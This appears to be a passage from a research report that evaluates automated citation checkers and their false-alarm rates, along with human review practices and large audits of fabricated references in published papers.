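About three quarters of CiteAudit's flags were right on a test set where 14% of the references were bad, but that share would be lower where bad references are rarer. In a list of 1,000 references with 20 bad ones, the same rates would produce 19 correct flags and about 51 false alarms, so nearly three flags in four would be wrong. Looking up 70 references instead of 1,000 would still save the reviewer a lot of work, as long as nobody deletes a reference just because the software flagged it. Li and colleagues also want people to check flagged references by hand, because a false accusation could damage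 an author's reputation.

Results on made-up errors can be a poor guide to results on real ones. In a test set where Shi and colleagues had altered some of the references themselves, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references. On real manuscripts, it wrongly flagged almost half of the genuine references. The false alarm rate of GPTZero, a commercial checker, also rose, from 17% to 47%. Shi and colleagues still call the two sets of results strongly consistent, because GPTZero caught the same share of fake references in both. They suspect that general models don't reliably search for a reference even when told to.

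This makes it hard to know how well CiteCheck would handle real errors, because the only available results are on artificial ones. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, used GPT-4o-mini to corrupt some of their physics references. The checker then sorted 792 references into correct, slightly wrong and fabricated with 88.9% accuracy. Its F1 score was 98% on wholly fabricated references but only 82% on references to real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year. A reviewer might therefore rely on it to tell whether a paper exists, but check the details more closely.

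Links are easier to test. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three models a tool that opens each link and checks whether the Internet Archive has a copy of the page. The models could replace dead links before answering. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and from about 5–6% to below 1% for the other two. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block programs. When the team opened a sample of these in a browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible, so a reviewer could leave such links until last.

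#### Judging whether the evidence supports the answer

In *TripleCheck*, González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) tried to automate the support check at the drug company Novo Nordisk. Their program breaks an answer into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "albendazole, treats, lymphatic filariasis". It looks for each triple in the retrieved text and in a knowledge graph, a database of relations gathered from papers, trials and patents. It then shows the reviewer which triples are supported by both, one or neither.

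TripleCheck had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.70 on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people have compared with paper abstracts. If its recall on unsupported claims is similar, it would miss about three in ten of them. The rate could differ in a survey, because SciFact's claims are not a model's answers to set questions.

About a tenth of SciFact's unsupported or contradicted claims had support only in the knowledge graph. That support is useful for checking whether a medical statement is true, but it could mislead someone who asks what one paper reports, because a true statement may not appear in that paper. Short triples can also leave out conditions, such as that the leaflet paper's kappa covers only the practice round.

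Reviewers can also use an automated checker's confidence to decide what to skip, but in one set of tests high confidence was less reliable for scientific claims. Zhan and colleagues' evaluation program first gives each claim to a small model and accepts a "supported" verdict if that model is more than 99% confident. Verdicts with this confidence were right 98% of the time on claims about Wikipedia, but only 90% of the time on scientific claims. If a team skipped every answer above 99%, about one in ten of the skipped scientific verdicts would be wrong, rather than the one in a hundred they might expect from the confidence score.

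#### What happens when people follow the flags

Flagging flawed claims can save reviewers a lot of time. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a paper's claims against other literature, the paper's derivations and sometimes its code. Its report lists flawed claims first and supported ones last. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers with the report found 9.4 problems per paper in 24.8 minutes (2.6 minutes per problem), while reviewers working alone found 5.6 in 95.6 minutes (17 minutes per problem).

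These problems were in the papers themselves, not in a model's answers about them. Many of the extra finds presumably came straight from the report. The system also labelled 6.8% of flawed or questionable claims as supported. A reviewer who works down the list and stops when time runs out will probably never question those claims.

Reviewers may be unable to catch an unflagged error even if they look at it. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched six researchers with food-science experience check a model's answers against the facts it had retrieved. The researchers noticed some gaps from their own knowledge, but could not verify information that was missing from both that knowledge and the retrieved facts.

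Checking a random sample of the unflagged answers gives some protection, but a reviewer can find no errors in the sample even when some exist. In the example with 1,000 answers, 900 were unflagged and 8 of those were wrong. A reviewer who checked 300 of the 900, with a 54% chance of catching each error in the sample, would have about a one-in-five chance of finding none.

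## Fabricated references that passed human checks into print

Authors, peer reviewers and editors all have a chance to notice a reference to a study that doesn't exist. The fabricated references that still reach print show what these checks miss outside experiments.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, nearly published a fabricated reference himself. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview, he said he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked every one. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor queried a reference that the chatbot had made up. The reference had already passed several layers of peer review, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

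Few of the NASA scientists checked references, but Topaz was looking for this kind of error. From his account, he may have overlooked the entry, or the chatbot may have added it after he checked the list. Anyone who checks a reference list and then asks a model to improve the prose needs to check the list again.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for fabricated references in about 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). The rest were a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

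The team's program extracted the title from each reference and found 95.1% of the titles in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A reference whose title wasn't found could still be real, because it may be to a news article or the software may have misread the title. The team therefore used GPT-4o-mini to remove references that did not look academic, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second attempt at extracting the titles cut it to 1.54%, and the program looked up the remaining references on Google Scholar.

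Some genuine references still had no match, so the team did not declare any individual reference fake. Instead, it used the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the rise above it as hallucination. For example, if 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated share of hallucinated references would be 0.4%. The actual unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, which supports the method. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also add to the estimate.

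| | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that these trends continued to December. They call this estimate conservative. It could be too low partly because the program accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake that other authors had copied could count as real.

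Most of the affected papers contain only a few fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore unreliable. If one of a paper's 50 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

A familiar author's name also does little to show that a reference is genuine. Real researchers named in invented references on arXiv had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. Readers who trust a source because they know its author would be especially likely to accept these fakes.

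### What moderators and journals removed

Zhao and colleagues also analyzed 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of hallucinated references passed moderation. ArXiv doesn't ask its moderators to audit reference lists, and they probably stopped many of the fakes by rejecting manuscripts for other faults. The 78.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how many fakes moderators would miss if they looked for them.

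The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. It reports that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Reviewers, editors or authors could have removed the rest. The comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected. It may also understate how careful journals were, because some unmatched references are genuine and nobody had a reason to remove those.

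Hallucination rates showed no consistent trend with journal impact across the middle 80% of biomedical journals, but they were clearly lower in the top tenth and clearly higher in the bottom tenth.

### The biomedical trend

After his own near miss, Topaz led an audit of papers that PubMed Central received between January 2023 and February 2026. He and his colleagues published it in May 2026 as a letter to *The Lancet*, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* quotes at length. Their program examined 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, which identifies a record in the main biomedical index. It compared the title in each reference with the title of the record under that number. Further filters, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, excluded mismatches caused by formatting or shortened titles. The program then searched four databases for the remaining titles and classed a reference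 as fabricated if its title was in none of them.

The audit's program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Three people checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabrications. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 level. The letter's "more than 12 times" is the increase in fabricated references, not in affected papers. There were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. So the average number per affected paper also rose, from about 1.1 in 2023 to about 1.6 in early 2026.

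*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites the two large audits together as evidence that the problem is widespread. Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, but they differ on how common fake references are. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a hallucinated share of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 fake references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the *Lancet* letter's figure for late 2025.

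Topaz and colleagues' reliance on PubMed numbers probably explains much of this gap. An invented article has no PubMed number, so they could find it only if the reference carried a wrong one. They excluded the 23% of references without a number. Most of these were to websites, books and similar sources, but references to invented articles would often lack a number too. Their rate of one paper in 277 is therefore probably well below the true rate. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if other changes made references harder to match.

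#### Fakes that stay in the literature

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. That means they had acted on about 45. Many of the others were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the fakes.

A fabricated reference may go uncorrected even after somebody notices it. In November 2025, a paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* cited a nonexistent *Nature* article, supposedly by a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions. The Springer Nature journal had still not updated the paper a year later, according to the site's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

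Fabricated references in review articles matter most to people who survey a literature, because they use reviews to find studies. Topaz told 林 that reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Reviews cite more sources, which may account for much of the difference.

### What researchers say about checking

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle references, recruiting them through social media and by emailing 300 authors and committee members of eight AI and computer security conferences. They excluded three of the 97 respondents for contradictory answers. Of the remaining 94, 75 used AI tools, and 65 of those 75 (86.7%) said they always look up a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. But 39 of the 94 (41.5%) admitted they had copied a reference entry from the internet without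 checking it.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people may have exaggerated how careful they are. That is plausible, but the two answers don't contradict each other. The second question covered entries from any website at any time in a person's career, and 26 of the 39 said they had done this only rarely. Someone could look up every AI-generated reference on Google Scholar and then paste the entry from there without reading it. At least ten of the 94 respondents must have given both answers, because 65 and 39 add up to 104, and they could all have been telling the truth.

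Copying citation entries can also cause errors. Sixteen conference papers cited AugMix, a real machine-learning paper, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to a probable source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts papers and their peer reviews, so it could have occurred without a language model.

Nobody observed the survey's respondents, so it can't show how often they actually check references. People who care about references may also have been more willing to answer. *GHOSTCITE* reports that participants who used AI inserted more invalid citations, but its questionnaire did not measure this. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment seldom opened links. Researchers preparing a paper may well check more, but Topaz's list still contained a fake reference, even though he could truthfully have said that he checked every one.

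Peer reviewers say they check much less. Of the 30 who answered, 7 said they check reference lists carefully, 18 said they skim them and 5 said they don't look. Twenty-four had never suspected that a submission contained a fake reference. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking. Xu and colleagues asked all 94 respondents who is mainly responsible for references, and 86 said the authors.

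Careful checking also takes a lot of work without automatic citation checkers, and even with them people have to review the flags. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in 56,381 papers from the eight conferences. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing them and confirmed that 739 were invalid, including 603 that they could not trace. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. An untraceable reference isn't proof that an author used AI, since much of the 2025 rate already existed before language models were common.

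Knowing how language models work does not prevent these errors. Researchers in computational linguistics build and study such models, but *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found hallucinated references in 20 of the field's conference papers in 2024 and in 275, or 2.59%, in 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 such references in the 2025 proceedings of one large conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

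### Why published fakes give no catch rate

An audit of published papers counts only the fabricated references that remain, and nobody recorded how many authors and editors had already removed. The 146,932 estimated for 2025 would be what was left of about 294,000 if they had caught half, or of about 1.5 million if they had caught 90%. The published papers would look the same either way, so we can't tell from them how well a reviewer would do by deliberately checking every reference.

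Some authors may not have been trying to catch fakes. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit could not determine the cause, but it lists misconduct, paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and careless use of AI as possibilities. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fake, so it seems unlikely that anyone had checked the list.

Invented references should also be much rarer when a reviewer uses a program to ask set questions about a fixed collection of PDFs. The program can copy the title and authors from its record of the file it searched. The risk returns if the model writes the reference itself, as Mixtral did for the NASA scientists, or if the survey's author later asks a chatbot for background reading.

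Newer models also invent fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced fake citations, although some other models still did. The papers in the two large audits are too old to reflect this improvement, and the rate of fabricated references in new papers may fall.

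But existing fakes will remain a problem. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that seem to exist only as references in other papers, so someone who looks up an invented title may find an entry and conclude that the paper is real.

None of these audits counts real papers cited for claims they don't contain, an error that Zhao and colleagues describe as more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Suppose a survey cites the leaflet paper as evidence that annotators agreed on all 200 leaflets. The title, authors and year are correct, so the reference would pass both large audits. Someone checking the claim would have to read as far as Appendix B to catch the error. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 48 of 84 people said they always check that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it.
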